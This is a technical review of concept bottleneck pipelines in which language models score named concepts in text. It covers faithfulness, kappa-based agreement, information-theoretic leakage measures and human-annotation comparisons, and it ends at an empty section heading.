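# Faithfulness of concept scores produced by language models inside bottleneck pipelines

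## How a language model scores concepts inside a bottleneck pipeline

A concept bottleneck scores an input on several named concepts, then predicts a label from those scores alone. For a restaurant review, the concepts might be food quality, service and noise, and the label might be the reviewer's star rating. Users can see why the system predicted three stars by checking which scores raised the prediction and which lowered it. Since 2023, developers of concept bottlenecks for text have often used a large language model such as GPT-4 to assign the scores. These scores explain the prediction only to the extent that each one measures the concept it is named after.

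Koh, Nguyen and colleagues named the design in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), although image researchers had tried similar models a decade earlier. They wrote it as ŷ = f(g(x)), where g turns the input x, such as a passage of text, into k concept scores, and f turns those scores into ŷ, a prediction of the task label. Because f never receives x, the input can affect the prediction only through the scores.

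Koh and colleagues worked with images, including a dataset of 36,369 knee x-rays that radiologists had already scored for ten clinical concepts, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. They could use these scores to train g and to measure how closely it reproduced each concept on new x-rays. They treated this measurement as a precondition for intervention, which means replacing a concept score by hand and reading off the new prediction. They would not expect interventions to give meaningful results where the predicted concepts do not match the true ones. For text, the main reason to use a language model is that human concept labels are scarce and expensive. But a pipeline without those labels has no human scores to check the model's scores against, as Koh and colleagues did.

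### One restaurant review in the Text Bottleneck Model

*Interpretable-by-Design Text Understanding with Iteratively Generated Concept Bottleneck* (Ludan, Lyu and colleagues, 2023) introduces the Text Bottleneck Model, in which GPT-4 both invents the concepts and scores them. To find a new concept, the program collects training texts that have similar scores on the current concepts but that the system predicts badly. Suppose the only concepts so far are "Atmosphere" and "Food Quality". If a three-star reviewer likes the food and the ambience but finds the menu short, the review gets +1 on both concepts, the same as an entirely positive five-star review. Given such reviews, GPT-4 can propose "Menu Variety", which tells the two apart. The program keeps a proposed concept if it improves prediction on a sample of the training texts, and repeats the search for 30 rounds.

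Each concept is a short written record. Ludan and colleagues give GPT-4 this one, for product reviews, as a model to follow:

| Part of the record | Content for "Build Quality" |
|---|---|
| Description | Craftsmanship, durability and overall construction of the product |
| Question | "What does the review say about the build quality of the product?" |
| Allowed answers | Positive, negative, uncertain, not applicable |
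| Response guide | Positive for sturdy make or good materials; negative for flimsy or breakable goods; uncertain for vague or mixed remarks; not applicable if the review never mentions the matter |
| Response mapping | Positive +1, negative −1, the other two 0 |

For the concept "Menu Variety", the question is "How does the review describe the variety and originality of the menu?" The prompt tells GPT-4 to copy out snippets that could support each allowed answer and weigh them against the response guide before answering. In the example from Ludan and colleagues, GPT-4 picks the snippet "food for everyone, with 4 generations to feed" and answers "wide variety", which the program turns into a concept score of +1. The human reader gets the snippet as evidence, but only the score goes on to the next step. The snippet suggests a broad menu but gives no evidence of its originality, which is also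 part of the question.

Ludan and colleagues call the scoring zero-shot because GPT-4 sees no labelled examples of the concept being scored. The prompt does contain one worked example, for build quality. In that example, sturdy packaging does not count as a sturdy product, and a buyer's general disappointment is rated "uncertain" because it does not concern how the product was made. The instructions therefore warn against the obvious mistakes, but GPT-4 may still make them. A score of 0 is also ambiguous, because a review gets 0 if its remarks are mixed or vague, if it does not mention the concept, or if GPT-4 returns output that the program cannot read.

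The last step is a prediction layer, a simple model that turns the concept scores into the task label. For star ratings it is a linear regression,

ŷ = b + w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w_K s_K,

where s₁ to s_K are the scores on the K concepts and the program learns the weights w and the constant b from about 250 labelled reviews. In the worked example the review scores positively on "Customer Recommendation" and "Menu Variety" and negatively on "Atmosphere" and "Value for Money", and the prediction comes out at 3 stars. Invented weights show the arithmetic for these four concepts. With b = 3 and weights of 0.9, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7, the sum is 3 + 0.9 + 0.2 − 0.4 − 0.7 = 3. If the +1 for menu variety should have been −1, the sum drops to 2.6.

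### Where the language model does its work

The Text Bottleneck Model uses an annotator model, a language model that reads a text and a concept definition and returns the score. It queries the annotator for every new text, so the number of queries grows with the number of concepts times the number of texts. In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) calculated that a dataset of 560,000 texts and 476 concepts would require 266,560,000 queries.

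A cheaper arrangement uses the large model only to score training data, then trains a smaller network to imitate those scores. *Interpreting Pretrained Language Models via Concept Bottlenecks* (Tan, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) does this with a method called C³M. The prompt gives ChatGPT, running GPT-4, three reviews that people have labelled "positive", "negative" and "unknown" for a concept, and ChatGPT labels further reviews in the same format. A smaller network such as BERT or GPT-2 learns from the mixture of human and ChatGPT labels, then scores new texts without querying ChatGPT. Its scores can be wrong because ChatGPT mislabelled training texts or because the smaller network imitates the labels badly. *Distilling LLM Reasoning into Graph of Concept Predictors* (early 2026) addresses the second problem by training a separate small predictor for each concept, so that developers can see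 which predictors fail to match the large model, though this doesn't show whether the large model was right.

Imitation also makes the scores harder to interpret. In C³M, the prediction layer receives the smaller network's graded activation for each concept, not the three-way label that a reader would recognise. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) had warned that such soft scores encode information beyond the concept, a problem known as leakage. Tan and colleagues also train the concept scores and the task prediction together, and count it as an advantage that this brings the activations closer to the task labels. This helps accuracy, but it is a reason for caution in reading the activation for "Food" as a statement about the food, since training has partly shaped that number to predict star ratings.

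CB-LLM, the system of Sun and colleagues, is similar, but ChatGPT writes only the list of concepts, separately for each class of the task. A sentence-embedding model, which turns text into a vector, then scores each training text for a concept by taking the dot product of their vectors. The program then uses the true task label to correct the scores, setting to zero every score for a concept from another class's list. A negative review therefore gets a training score of 0 for every concept on the positive list, even if it praises the lobster. This correction raised accuracy by 3.5% on average. The smaller network then learns to reproduce the corrected scores, which the task label has already filtered. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) describes a similar baseline for images, in which the annotation prompt names the picture's true class before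 asking whether a given concept appears in it. Newer designs are still compared with CB-LLM, including *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026), which places concept stages at several layers of a network.

The language model can also be used only to write the scoring rules, before any new text arrives. In *Interpretable Discriminative Text Representations via Agreement and Label Disentanglement*, Wang, Xu and Yang (2026) give a language model pairs of similar texts with opposite labels and ask it for a rule that separates them. Some of the rules concern surface form, such as "contains a final game score", and come with a regular expression, a search pattern that any computer applies identically. Others are instructions for a reader, such as to check whether a complaint invokes a statute without telling a personal story. Wang and colleagues describe scoring under their design as a pure function of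 the text, which is true of the regular expressions, but the other rules still need a reader. In their experiments, gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, applied those rules to the training data.

### What a faithful concept score is

A concept score is faithful if it depends on what the text says about the named concept and on nothing else. Two texts that say the same thing about the menu must get the same score for menu variety, even if they differ in how much they praise the waiters. If the texts say different things about the menu, their scores must differ as the response guide specifies. An annotator model that always answers "uncertain" meets the first requirement but fails the second.

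A faithful concept score reflects only what the text says, which excludes facts from elsewhere, even true ones. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026) gives the example of a text that names a famous actor without mentioning the person's work, and a codebook that asks for the stated occupation. "Actor" would be true of the person but wrong for the task, and the faithful answer is that the text does not say. Researchers can test faithfulness by editing texts. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) uses restaurant reviews in which people reversed the opinion of the food and left the opinion of the service unchanged, or vice versa. A sound measure of food sentiment should change with the food edits but not with the service edits. The paper tests probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, but the same reasoning applies to an annotator model's answers.

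People often confuse two meanings of "interpretable" when they discuss bottlenecks. It can mean that the prediction layer uses the scores as shown, or that the scores measure what their names say. The Text Bottleneck Model meets the first condition by construction, because the scores it displays are the ones that enter its weighted sum. The weighted sum doesn't show whether the second condition holds. If someone swapped the names "Food Quality" and "Menu Variety" in a finished system but left the scoring questions unchanged, every prediction would stay the same, but every explanation that mentioned either concept would be false.

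For the same reason, accurate predictions are weak evidence that the concept scores are good. On three sentiment classification datasets, Ludan and colleagues' Text Bottleneck Model reached an average accuracy of 0.896, against 0.900 for a version of GPT-3.5 they had trained directly on the task. Mislabeled concept scores could have contributed to that accuracy just as well. *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors* (2024) describes the general approach as black-box algorithms that extract concepts, followed by a fully transparent model that makes the prediction, so only the second step is transparent. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) traced concept predictions back to the input images and found that the concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in them.

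### K smaller black boxes

Wang and colleagues use this gap to object to querying a model for each concept. People want a bottleneck because they cannot see how a large model gets from a text to a label, but the same kind of model produces the concept scores, and they cannot see how it does that either. A bottleneck with K concepts therefore contains K classifications, each as opaque as the original one. For example, someone who asks why the review got +1 for menu variety gets the same kind of answer that the bottleneck was meant to replace.

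GPT-4's scoring of concepts in the Text Bottleneck Model seems to be opaque, but this matters less when the question is narrow. Someone with the review in hand can usually tell within seconds whether it praises the menu, without knowing how GPT-4 works. Checking a predicted rating is much harder, since two sensible readers can weigh cold soup against a charming waiter differently. Ludan and colleagues had people score the same concepts, one at a time. GPT-4's scores held up far better for restaurant reviews than for fake news, and the comparison pointed to problems with particular concepts that a single verdict of "fake" would not have revealed. For "Fact Checking", for example, GPT-4 asserted that a text could be fact-checked even though GPT-4 had no outside source to consult.

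How well the reply holds depends on the concepts. Three of the developers graded the concepts that GPT-4 had generated for six datasets and found that, on average, 9% were too hard to score relative to the task itself and 15% gave away the task label. Splitting up the problem helps little with those concepts. The reply also depends on people agreeing on the right answer, since a score for "subtle irony" is hard to check if careful readers disagree about what counts. Narrow questions make an audit possible, but someone has to carry it out, and a pipeline that nobody audits is in the position that Wang and colleagues describe. Wang and colleagues' own reading rules rely on the same reply, since a language model applies them and a second model from another company checks its answers.

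### Reliability, validity and the ways a score can fail

Checking a score can mean checking its reliability or its validity, which social scientists treat as separate properties. Reliability is how much a score stays the same when someone repeats the measurement with another run, prompt wording, model or person. Validity is how well the score measures the concept it is named after. For example, a bathroom scale that always reads three kilos too high is reliable but not valid.

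The usual yardstick for agreement is Cohen's kappa,

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the share of cases on which two annotators agree and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them uses each answer. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. The correction matters a good deal for concept scores, because most texts do not mention most concepts. In the restaurant data of Tan and colleagues, human annotators marked noise as "unknown" in 78.7% of reviews. ChatGPT's labels for noise matched the human ones 77.7% of the time, which sounds respectable until one notices that a program answering "unknown" to everything would have matched 78.7% and earned a kappa of 0.

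High agreement does not establish validity. A search pattern for final game scores might look for two numbers with a hyphen between them. Any two computers that run it will produce identical results, but both will wrongly count a court's 5-4 ruling as a game score. Wang and colleagues say in their introduction that social scientists call substantial agreement between coders "construct validity", but their mathematical analysis treats it as a check on reliability, which describes it better.

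Concept scores can be wrong in several ways, and agreement statistics catch only some of them. The simplest is random error, where the same prompt on the same review returns +1 for service today and 0 tomorrow, with no pattern. Unstable error has a pattern that changes with the set-up, as when a reworded question or a new version of the model shifts the scores of a whole group of reviews. Repeating the measurement under varied conditions reveals both, but it is much less effective at detecting error biased towards the task label. An annotator model that gives +1 for service to glowing reviews in which no waiter appears may do so on every run, and another model may well do the same. Because such scores look stable and help the prediction layer, neither kappa nor accuracy reveals the error.

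A label paraphrase, a concept that restates the task label, is a different kind of failure because its score can be correct. Ludan and colleagues ran their system five times on the restaurant data, and the two runs with the smallest prediction errors both contained such concepts, including "Overall Restaurant Quality". When Wang and colleagues used the Text Bottleneck Model to recognise sports news, the concept "mention of athlete or sports team" alone reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) of 0.972, compared with 0.980 for the complete bottleneck. A reader can check that score against the article and find it correct, but it explains the classification only by restating that the article is about sport.

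## When a concept score carries more information than its concept

Information theory offers a way to measure errors that lean towards the task label. It starts from entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. A yes/no label that is "yes" with probability p has an entropy of

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

which is 1 bit for a balanced label and 0 for a label that never varies. Mutual information is the average amount by which learning one thing reduces the uncertainty about another. If Y is the task label and C is the true value of a concept, then

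I(C; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | C),

where H(Y | C) is the uncertainty about the label that remains once someone knows the concept. The result is 0 if the concept gives no clue to the label.

A useful concept should carry some information about the label, or the prediction layer could do nothing with it. Leakage is the excess. If S is the score that the annotator model records, there is task leakage when

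I(S; Y) > I(C; Y),

so that the score tells us more about the label than the true value of the concept would. Inter-concept leakage is the same comparison with another concept in place of the label. For concepts i and j, it means that

I(Sᵢ; Cⱼ) > I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ).

Restaurants with good food often have good service, so the true value for food already helps predict the service. If the food score predicts the service better than the true value does, it contains information from elsewhere in the review. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) states both definitions as this kind of comparison.

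### Two annotators with the same kappa

Suppose the label is whether a reviewer recommends a restaurant, and the concept is whether the review praises the service. Each is true of half the reviews, and the two agree on 70% of them. Knowing the concept reduces uncertainty about the label from 1 bit to H(0.7) = 0.881 bits, so the concept carries 0.119 bits of information about the label.

Annotator A is always right when the label and the concept agree. When they differ, which happens in 30% of texts, it copies the label half the time. So it is wrong on 15% of texts, and its kappa with the true concept is (0.85 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.70. Its scores also match the label on 85% of texts, so they carry 1 − H(0.85) = 0.390 bits about the label, more than three times as much as the concept does.

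Annotator B is also wrong on 15% of texts and also has a kappa of 0.70, but its errors are random. Its scores match the label on only 64% of texts (0.7 × 0.85 + 0.3 × 0.15), so they carry 0.057 bits about the label, less than half of what the concept carries.

Kappa gives no reason to prefer either annotator, but someone who measured only accuracy would choose A, whose score predicts the label 85% of the time, when the true concept could predict it only 70% of the time. The prediction layer would then give the service score more weight than service itself warrants.

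### How noise can hide a leak

Comparing I(S; Y) with I(C; Y) works for annotator A but can fail when a score is both leaky and noisy, because random errors destroy information about the label, whatever its source. Flipping a quarter of A's scores at random reduces I(S; Y) to 0.090 bits. This is below I(C; Y), which is 0.119 bits, so the comparison doesn't reveal the leak, even though A still copies the label.

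A conditional measure avoids this problem. It asks whether the score says anything about the label once the true concept is known:

I(S; Y | C) > 0.

In practice, this means grouping the texts by the true concept and checking whether the score still predicts the label within each group. Among reviews that praise the service, a faithful score is always the same, so it cannot separate reviewers who recommend the restaurant from those who do not. Random errors cannot separate them either, because they are equally common for both kinds of reviewer. A score copied from the label does separate them, and adding noise weakens its link with the label without removing it.

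| Score | Kappa with the true concept | Bits about the label | Bits about the label, given the concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true concept | 1.00 | 0.119 | 0 |
| Annotator A | 0.70 | 0.390 | 0.310 |
| Annotator B | 0.70 | 0.057 | 0 |
| Annotator A with a quarter of scores flipped | 0.35 | 0.090 | 0.042 |

If I(S; Y) exceeds I(C; Y), then I(S; Y | C) must be positive, because the score and the concept together carry I(C; Y) + I(S; Y | C) bits about the label, and this cannot be less than the score carries alone. The last row of the table shows that I(S; Y | C) can also be positive when I(S; Y) does not exceed I(C; Y).

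### How leakage arose in trained image models

Researchers first noticed leakage in image models, where it came from training. Koh and colleagues had compared three ways of fitting a bottleneck. In independent training, the concept network learns from true concept labels and the prediction layer learns from true concept values. In sequential training, the prediction layer learns from the concept network's outputs instead. In joint training, both parts learn at once by minimising the task error plus λ times the concept error, where the developer chooses λ.

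Joint training rewards the concept network for anything that helps the task. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues tested this on knee x-rays by allowing each model only one of the ten clinical concepts. When they predicted the severity of arthritis from the true value of a single concept, the typical error was between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the concept. Jointly trained models with a single concept had errors between 0.44 and 0.50, almost as low as the 0.42 from joint training with all ten. The score named after one concept evidently carried much of the information the network could extract from the x-ray.

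Separating the two stages does not fully solve the problem, as Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They took images of handwritten digits, removed every four and five, and trained a network to score two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five". Both concepts were false for every image, so the correct labels carried no information about the digit. A second network then had to tell odd digits from even ones using only the two scores. It should have been right 50% of the time, but it was right 69%.

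The first network was trained without the odd/even labels, so the task could not have shaped its scores. But the scores were probabilities, which reflect how far an image lies from the boundary between "four" and "not four". Some digits look more like a four than others do, so the scores showed roughly where each image lay among all the images, and the second network could use that information.

### Why soft scores leak more than hard ones

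A soft score is a graded number, such as a probability of 0.03. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes a hard score as the category left after rounding. In the digit experiment, correct rounding would turn every score into "no" and leave nothing for the second network to use.

High concept accuracy does not prevent this kind of leak. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) argue in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* that training a score to predict its concept does not penalise it for encoding other information. On one image dataset, all their models predicted the concepts with 100% accuracy. The task was to identify an object's shape, about which the concepts gave little information. Two designs that pass on only hard values identified the shape about 24% of the time, while the ordinary soft bottleneck did so 99.9% of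 the time. The soft bottleneck's scores also retained some information about an image feature irrelevant to the task.

Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez responded to these problems in 2022 by making the concepts hard, which means rounding their scores. According to *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025), the 2022 method also lets each concept prediction depend on the others and adds a side-channel, a separate path for useful information that the concepts lack. The side-channel recovers some of the accuracy lost by rounding, but *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) objects that it reduces interpretability because part of the prediction no longer passes through named concepts.

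Researchers disagree about whether hard scores can leak. In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) treat leakage as impossible by definition when a network learns the concepts separately from the task and rounds its outputs. But Mahinpei and colleagues had found that even a modest number of meaningless hard concepts, defined by random cuts through the data, could together capture more about the images than expected.

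Annotator A seems to show that prompted models can leak label information even when they answer only yes or no. A yes/no score can carry up to 1 bit, but the service concept provides only 0.119 bits about the label, which leaves room for leakage. Rounding removes the fine gradations in a score, but it doesn't correct answers that are wrong in the direction of the label.

### What changes when a prompted model does the scoring

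In the Text Bottleneck Model, GPT-4 receives no gradient from the task, so training doesn't adjust its "Menu Variety" score to better predict stars. This is closest to sequential training, because the program fits the prediction layer to the outputs of a fixed annotator. GPT-4's answers are also discrete (hard) rather than probabilities. These features mostly prevent the two kinds of leakage found in image models, except in systems such as C³M that train a smaller network on the task as well.

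The language model that scores the concepts reads the whole text and can often infer the label. Unlike a network that has learned only to detect bone spurs and has no information about grades of arthritis, a language model has learned from many reviews that happy customers usually liked the waiter. When a review is vague about the waiter, the reviewer's mood is real evidence about the service.

Leakage can therefore raise an annotator's kappa even when the task plays no part in training. Suppose annotator B's errors arise because 30% of the texts are vague about service and B guesses at random, with even odds, on each of them. If it instead guessed the service from the label, it would be right on 70% of the vague texts, and its kappa would rise from 0.70 to 0.82. Its scores would be less faithful despite the higher kappa, because they would carry 0.259 bits about the label, more than twice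 what the concept carries. The faithful answer for a vague text is "uncertain", which the Text Bottleneck Model allows but cannot enforce.

Selection can also partly reproduce the effect of gradients, because the Text Bottleneck Model keeps only concepts that improve prediction. Suppose GPT-4 scores two equally relevant concepts, and the reviewer's mood affects only one of the scores. That score will tend to predict the star rating better, so its concept is more likely to be kept. GPT-4 itself never changes, but the final list can still favour the concepts whose scores leak the most label information. Later audits examine how much label information the scores in real text pipelines contain.

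### Measuring leakage

Parisini and colleagues turned the comparison between scores and true concepts into two measures. Concepts-task leakage for concept i is

CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(Sᵢ; Y) − I(Cᵢ; Y)] / H(Y)),

and interconcept leakage for concepts i and j is

ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, I(Sᵢ; Sⱼ) / √(H(Sᵢ)H(Sⱼ)) − I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ) / √(H(Cᵢ)H(Cⱼ))).

Dividing by the entropies puts both measures on a scale from 0 to 1, and averaging over concepts gives a figure for the whole model. Annotator A has a CTL of 0.271. For annotator B the difference is −0.061, which Parisini and colleagues would read as poor concept learning and set to 0. They would do the same with the noisy version of A, and so miss its leak. Unlike the definition given earlier, ICL compares two scores with each other, so it also rises when both scores share the same mistake.

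Experiments by Parisini and colleagues on images and tables show why concept accuracy cannot replace measures such as CTL. Two of their image models predicted the concepts perfectly. The researchers then gave each model's prediction layer the true concept values and compared its accuracy with that of a layer trained on true values. One model's layer was no less accurate, but the other's was 67 percentage points less accurate because it had come to depend on information that the true values lack. Across eight test settings, the correlation between CTL and this loss of accuracy ranged from 0.49 to 0.84.

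Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) computed both measures in *Measuring What Matters* on synthetic benchmarks, where researchers know every true concept because they generate the data. The task was to classify pictures of fictional robots from features such as foot shape. The values below come from one training run of each design.

| Design | How it handles concepts | CTL | ICL |
|---|---|---|---|
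| Standard bottleneck | One number per concept | 0.0523 | 0.0124 |
| Concept embedding model | A vector per concept | 0.0982 | 0.0240 |
| Probabilistic bottleneck | A probability distribution per concept | 0.1084 | 0.0414 |
| Energy-based bottleneck | Trains concept detection and label prediction together | 0.0017 | 0.0000 |

The richer representations leak about twice as much about the label as the single numbers do. The almost perfect result in the last row is misleading because, before any human correction, the energy-based model predicts the label from the picture itself and not from its concepts, so leaked information would help its predictions little. A low leakage score can therefore mean either that the concepts are free of leakage or that the model doesn't use them.

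Makonnen and colleagues estimate the conditional measure by training two classifiers to predict the label, one from the true concepts alone and the other from the true concepts and the scores together. The estimated leakage is how much lower the second classifier's average log loss is. In simulations with known amounts of leakage, the estimate generally fell as the true leakage fell. Some estimates were negative, although true leakage cannot be, and the results depended on the type of classifier. The smallest simulated datasets had 500 cases, about twice the 250 or so labelled reviews that the Text Bottleneck Model uses, so checking a text pipeline for leakage may take more data than building it.

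The formula also conditions on all the true concepts at once, so it misses some failures. If a food score copied the true value for service, it would add no information to a set that already includes service, and the estimate would be zero. The estimate would also be zero if a system swapped the names of two perfectly scored concepts. Conditioning on one concept at a time detects these errors when the copied concept helps predict the label, but it counts them as task leakage.

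Both kinds of measure need the true concept values, and for text these are usually human labels, which contain mistakes. Suppose people mislabel service at random on 10% of the reviews in the worked example. Measured against their labels, a perfect annotator would appear to leak 0.044 bits by either formula, because its scores contain information about service that the human labels lack. A small positive value is therefore weak evidence that an annotator leaks, unless the human labels are very accurate.

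Simpler tests compare accuracies. Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, define leakage as the amount by which a model's accuracy exceeds the best accuracy possible from the true concepts. By this measure, annotator A's leakage would be 15 percentage points and B's would be zero. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* trains classifiers on the concepts least related to the label, once with true values and once with predicted ones, and compares their accuracies. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) shuffles the concept labels before training, which should reduce accuracy to chance, but an image model that generates its own concept annotations stayed almost as accurate as before.

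One test for extra information needs no true concept values. Skirzyński and colleagues replaced a model's graded scores with rounded ones, which removes the gradations without changing any answer. They did this in a label-free bottleneck, a design for automatically labelled concepts, with labels from CLIP, a model that matches images to text. Accuracy on the affected robots fell by 11.3 points. A standard bottleneck trained on correctly labelled concepts lost no accuracy, but its design also differs, so the labels may not explain the whole difference. The test would not detect extra information in annotator A's answers, because they are already round.

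### The dispute over benign leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is necessary because real concept lists are incomplete, although most researchers treat leakage as a defect. Someone who has to recognise reptiles from a list that omits scales will make mistakes, however well they score the other concepts. In the notation above, with X for the whole input, I(Y; X | C) is greater than zero, and a model that uses only the listed concepts cannot use that information. *In Defense of Information Leakage* explicitly applies this point to pipelines that take their concepts from large pretrained models, whose lists are also incomplete.

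On this account, each concept's representation must split into a part that stands for the concept, which a user can correct, and a residual part that holds everything else. Leakage is then benign if the residuals supply the label information that the concepts lack (sufficiency) and the information specific to each concept stays in the part that stands for it (localization). To encourage both, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a training penalty for task errors that remain after every concept has been set to its true value. A proof links the penalty to sufficiency, but the support for localization is only a hypothesis, that networks drift towards simple solutions, and some supporting experiments.

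On bird photographs, a bottleneck with minimal leakage and only 22 of the usual 112 concepts identified the species 47.6% of the time. A model with the same 22 concepts and 500 additional unnamed values reached 73.3%. This larger model predicted the concepts about equally well and remained more accurate when users corrected them. On average, the two models shared 4.3 of their five most heavily weighted concepts for each species, while two training runs of the low-leakage design shared 4.5. This is good evidence that leakage need not ruin accuracy or correction. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) takes a middle position, in which controlled leakage about the task can be useful but leakage between concepts is always undesirable.

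The case is weaker for an auditor who reads only the concept names and scores. Espinosa Zarlenga concedes that this reader cannot fully reconstruct the leaky model's reasoning, but replies that no model can fully explain its predictions with an incomplete list of concepts. This seems to confuse explaining the bird's true species with explaining the model's prediction. The 22 scores in a clean bottleneck fully explain the model's answer, even a wrong one, because the answer depends on nothing else, though they cannot explain why the bird belongs to its species. In the leaky model, two birds may have the same 22 scores and still receive different predictions.

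Text pipelines have a more basic difficulty, because benign leakage requires a separate place for the residual and a score of +1 has none. If annotator A records +1 for service because the reviewer liked the restaurant, the same number contains both the leaked information and the concept. The auditor cannot tell them apart, and a user who corrects the score overwrites both. A's leak is therefore not benign by Espinosa Zarlenga's definition. The suggested training penalty would not help, since it requires true concept values and a trainable scoring model.

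An auditor who checks only the scores that disagree with the label, such as praise for the service in a review that does not recommend the restaurant, would find none of annotator A's mistakes. A makes mistakes only by agreeing with the label, so all the scores that disagree are correct, while 18% of those that agree are wrong. The same check would be useful for annotator B, because 29% of B's scores that disagree with the label are wrong, compared with 7% of the rest.

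A text pipeline could adapt the defence by adding a separate score for the annotator's overall impression and showing it to the auditor under that name. Kalampalikis and colleagues do something similar for images, with a side-channel whose influence they limit and measure. But adding a channel does not by itself keep other information out of the named scores. When Mahinpei and colleagues gave a jointly trained network a spare output for a missing concept, the spare output did not reliably learn that concept, and the named outputs still carried information about one another.

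## Comparisons of model concept scores with human annotations

The most direct way to check an annotator model is to have people score the same texts for the same concepts and measure how often the scores match. This treats the human scores as the true concept values, which they only approximate, but it counts the model's errors whatever their cause. Most checks on text pipelines are small, and they define a match differently.

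### Raw agreement and rare concepts

The percentage of answers on which people and a model agree depends heavily on how often the concept appears. Suppose both read 100 reviews and record whether each reviewer complains about noise.

| | Model says yes | Model says no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People say yes | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| People say no | 4 | 86 | 90 |
| Total | 8 | 92 | 100 |

The answers match on 4 + 86 = 90 reviews, so p_o, the raw agreement, is 0.90. Cohen's kappa, (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e), also needs p_e, the agreement expected by chance. People say yes to 10% of the reviews and the model to 8%, so by chance both would say yes on 0.10 × 0.08 = 0.008 of the reviews and no on 0.90 × 0.92 = 0.828. These add up to 0.836, which gives

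κ = (0.90 − 0.836) / (1 − 0.836) = 0.39.

The model missed six of the ten complaints, and half of its yes answers were wrong. If half of the reviewers had complained about noise and the model had made five false positives and five false negatives, raw agreement would still be 90%, but kappa would be 0.80.

The same thing happens with real reviews. Tan and colleagues reported the raw accuracy of ChatGPT's labels against human labels for four concepts in 5,113 restaurant reviews and four concepts in 200 film reviews. The last column below is a rough estimate of kappa, which assumes that ChatGPT used "positive", "negative" and "unknown" as often as people did.

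| Concept | Most common human answer | ChatGPT accuracy | Estimated kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food | Positive, 40.8% | 77.9% | 0.66 |
| Service | Unknown, 48.2% | 78.7% | 0.66 |
| Ambiance | Unknown, 65.2% | 69.2% | 0.40 |
| Noise | Unknown, 78.7% | 77.7% | 0.37 |
| Acting | Negative, 38.0% | 73.0% | 0.59 |
| Storyline | Negative, 40.0% | 64.0% | 0.44 |
| Cinematography | Negative, 59.0% | 66.5% | 0.41 |
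| Emotional arousal | Negative, 37.0% | 60.5% | 0.40 |

ChatGPT was about as accurate on noise as on food, but the estimated kappa for noise is little more than half that for food. On ambiance, ChatGPT was only four percentage points more accurate than a program that always answers "unknown".

Each film concept appears in at least 70% of the reviews, so rarity does not explain the low figures for films. Two master's students labelled these reviews independently, and a third expert settled their disagreements. The students' labels agreed with an F1 score (a measure that combines missed and spurious labels) of 85.74%, so they seem to have found the task manageable. With only 200 reviews, though, each accuracy figure has a margin of error of about ±7 percentage points.

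Tan and colleagues also report that their best small network predicted restaurant concepts with 96.3% accuracy. This figure comes from an enlarged dataset in which ChatGPT supplied all the labels for six of the ten concepts and some of the labels for the other four, so it seems to measure largely how well the network reproduces ChatGPT's labels.

Kappa changes with the frequency of a concept even when the annotator's skill does not. An annotator might recognise 80% of the texts that mention a concept and correctly label 95% of the rest as negative. If half of the texts mention the concept, raw agreement is 87.5% and kappa is 0.75. If only 5% mention it, raw agreement rises to 94% but kappa falls to 0.55. The lower kappa is a useful warning, because 54% of the annotator's positive labels are now wrong, up from 6%.

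### The same questions put to people

Ludan and colleagues tested the Text Bottleneck Model by asking people the concept questions that GPT-4 had answered. The 98 participants, whom the researchers describe as crowd workers, were students in a graduate AI class who volunteered for extra credit. The questionnaire offered the same answers that GPT-4 could choose from, plus "None of the Above". If no answer had a clear majority, the researchers recorded the human answer as "uncertain".

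They measured agreement on each concept in two ways. Exact match is the share of texts on which GPT-4 gave the same answer as the students. Correlation compares the numerical scores and runs from −1 to 1.

| Measure | Restaurants, median | Restaurants, mean | Fake news, median | Fake news, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.814 | 0.759 | 0.317 | 0.305 |
| Exact match | 0.893 | 0.824 | 0.549 | 0.571 |

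Exact match is stricter than correlation in one respect, because it counts confusing "uncertain" with "not applicable" as a mismatch. Both usually become a score of 0, so confusing them usually changes neither the correlation nor the prediction. But exact match doesn't correct for chance agreement, so an annotator that answered "not applicable" to everything could do well on it even though its scores wouldn't correlate with the human ones. The restaurant correlation of 0.814 is therefore better evidence that GPT-4 could score most of these concepts than the exact-match rate of 0.893.

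Both measures are harder to interpret because the reference answer became "uncertain" when the students disagreed. GPT-4 therefore lost the point if it gave a definite answer that many of the students had given. Neither measure shows how often that happened.

Tan and colleagues used GPT-4 on the same collection of restaurant reviews, and its accuracy averaged 76% across their four concepts, compared with a mean exact match of 82% for the Text Bottleneck Model. The prompts may account for some of the difference, since the C³M prompt has no response guide. The concepts also differ, and some in the Text Bottleneck Model, such as "Customer Recommendation", are close to the reviewer's overall verdict, which is usually easy to find.

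### Why "Fact Checking" failed

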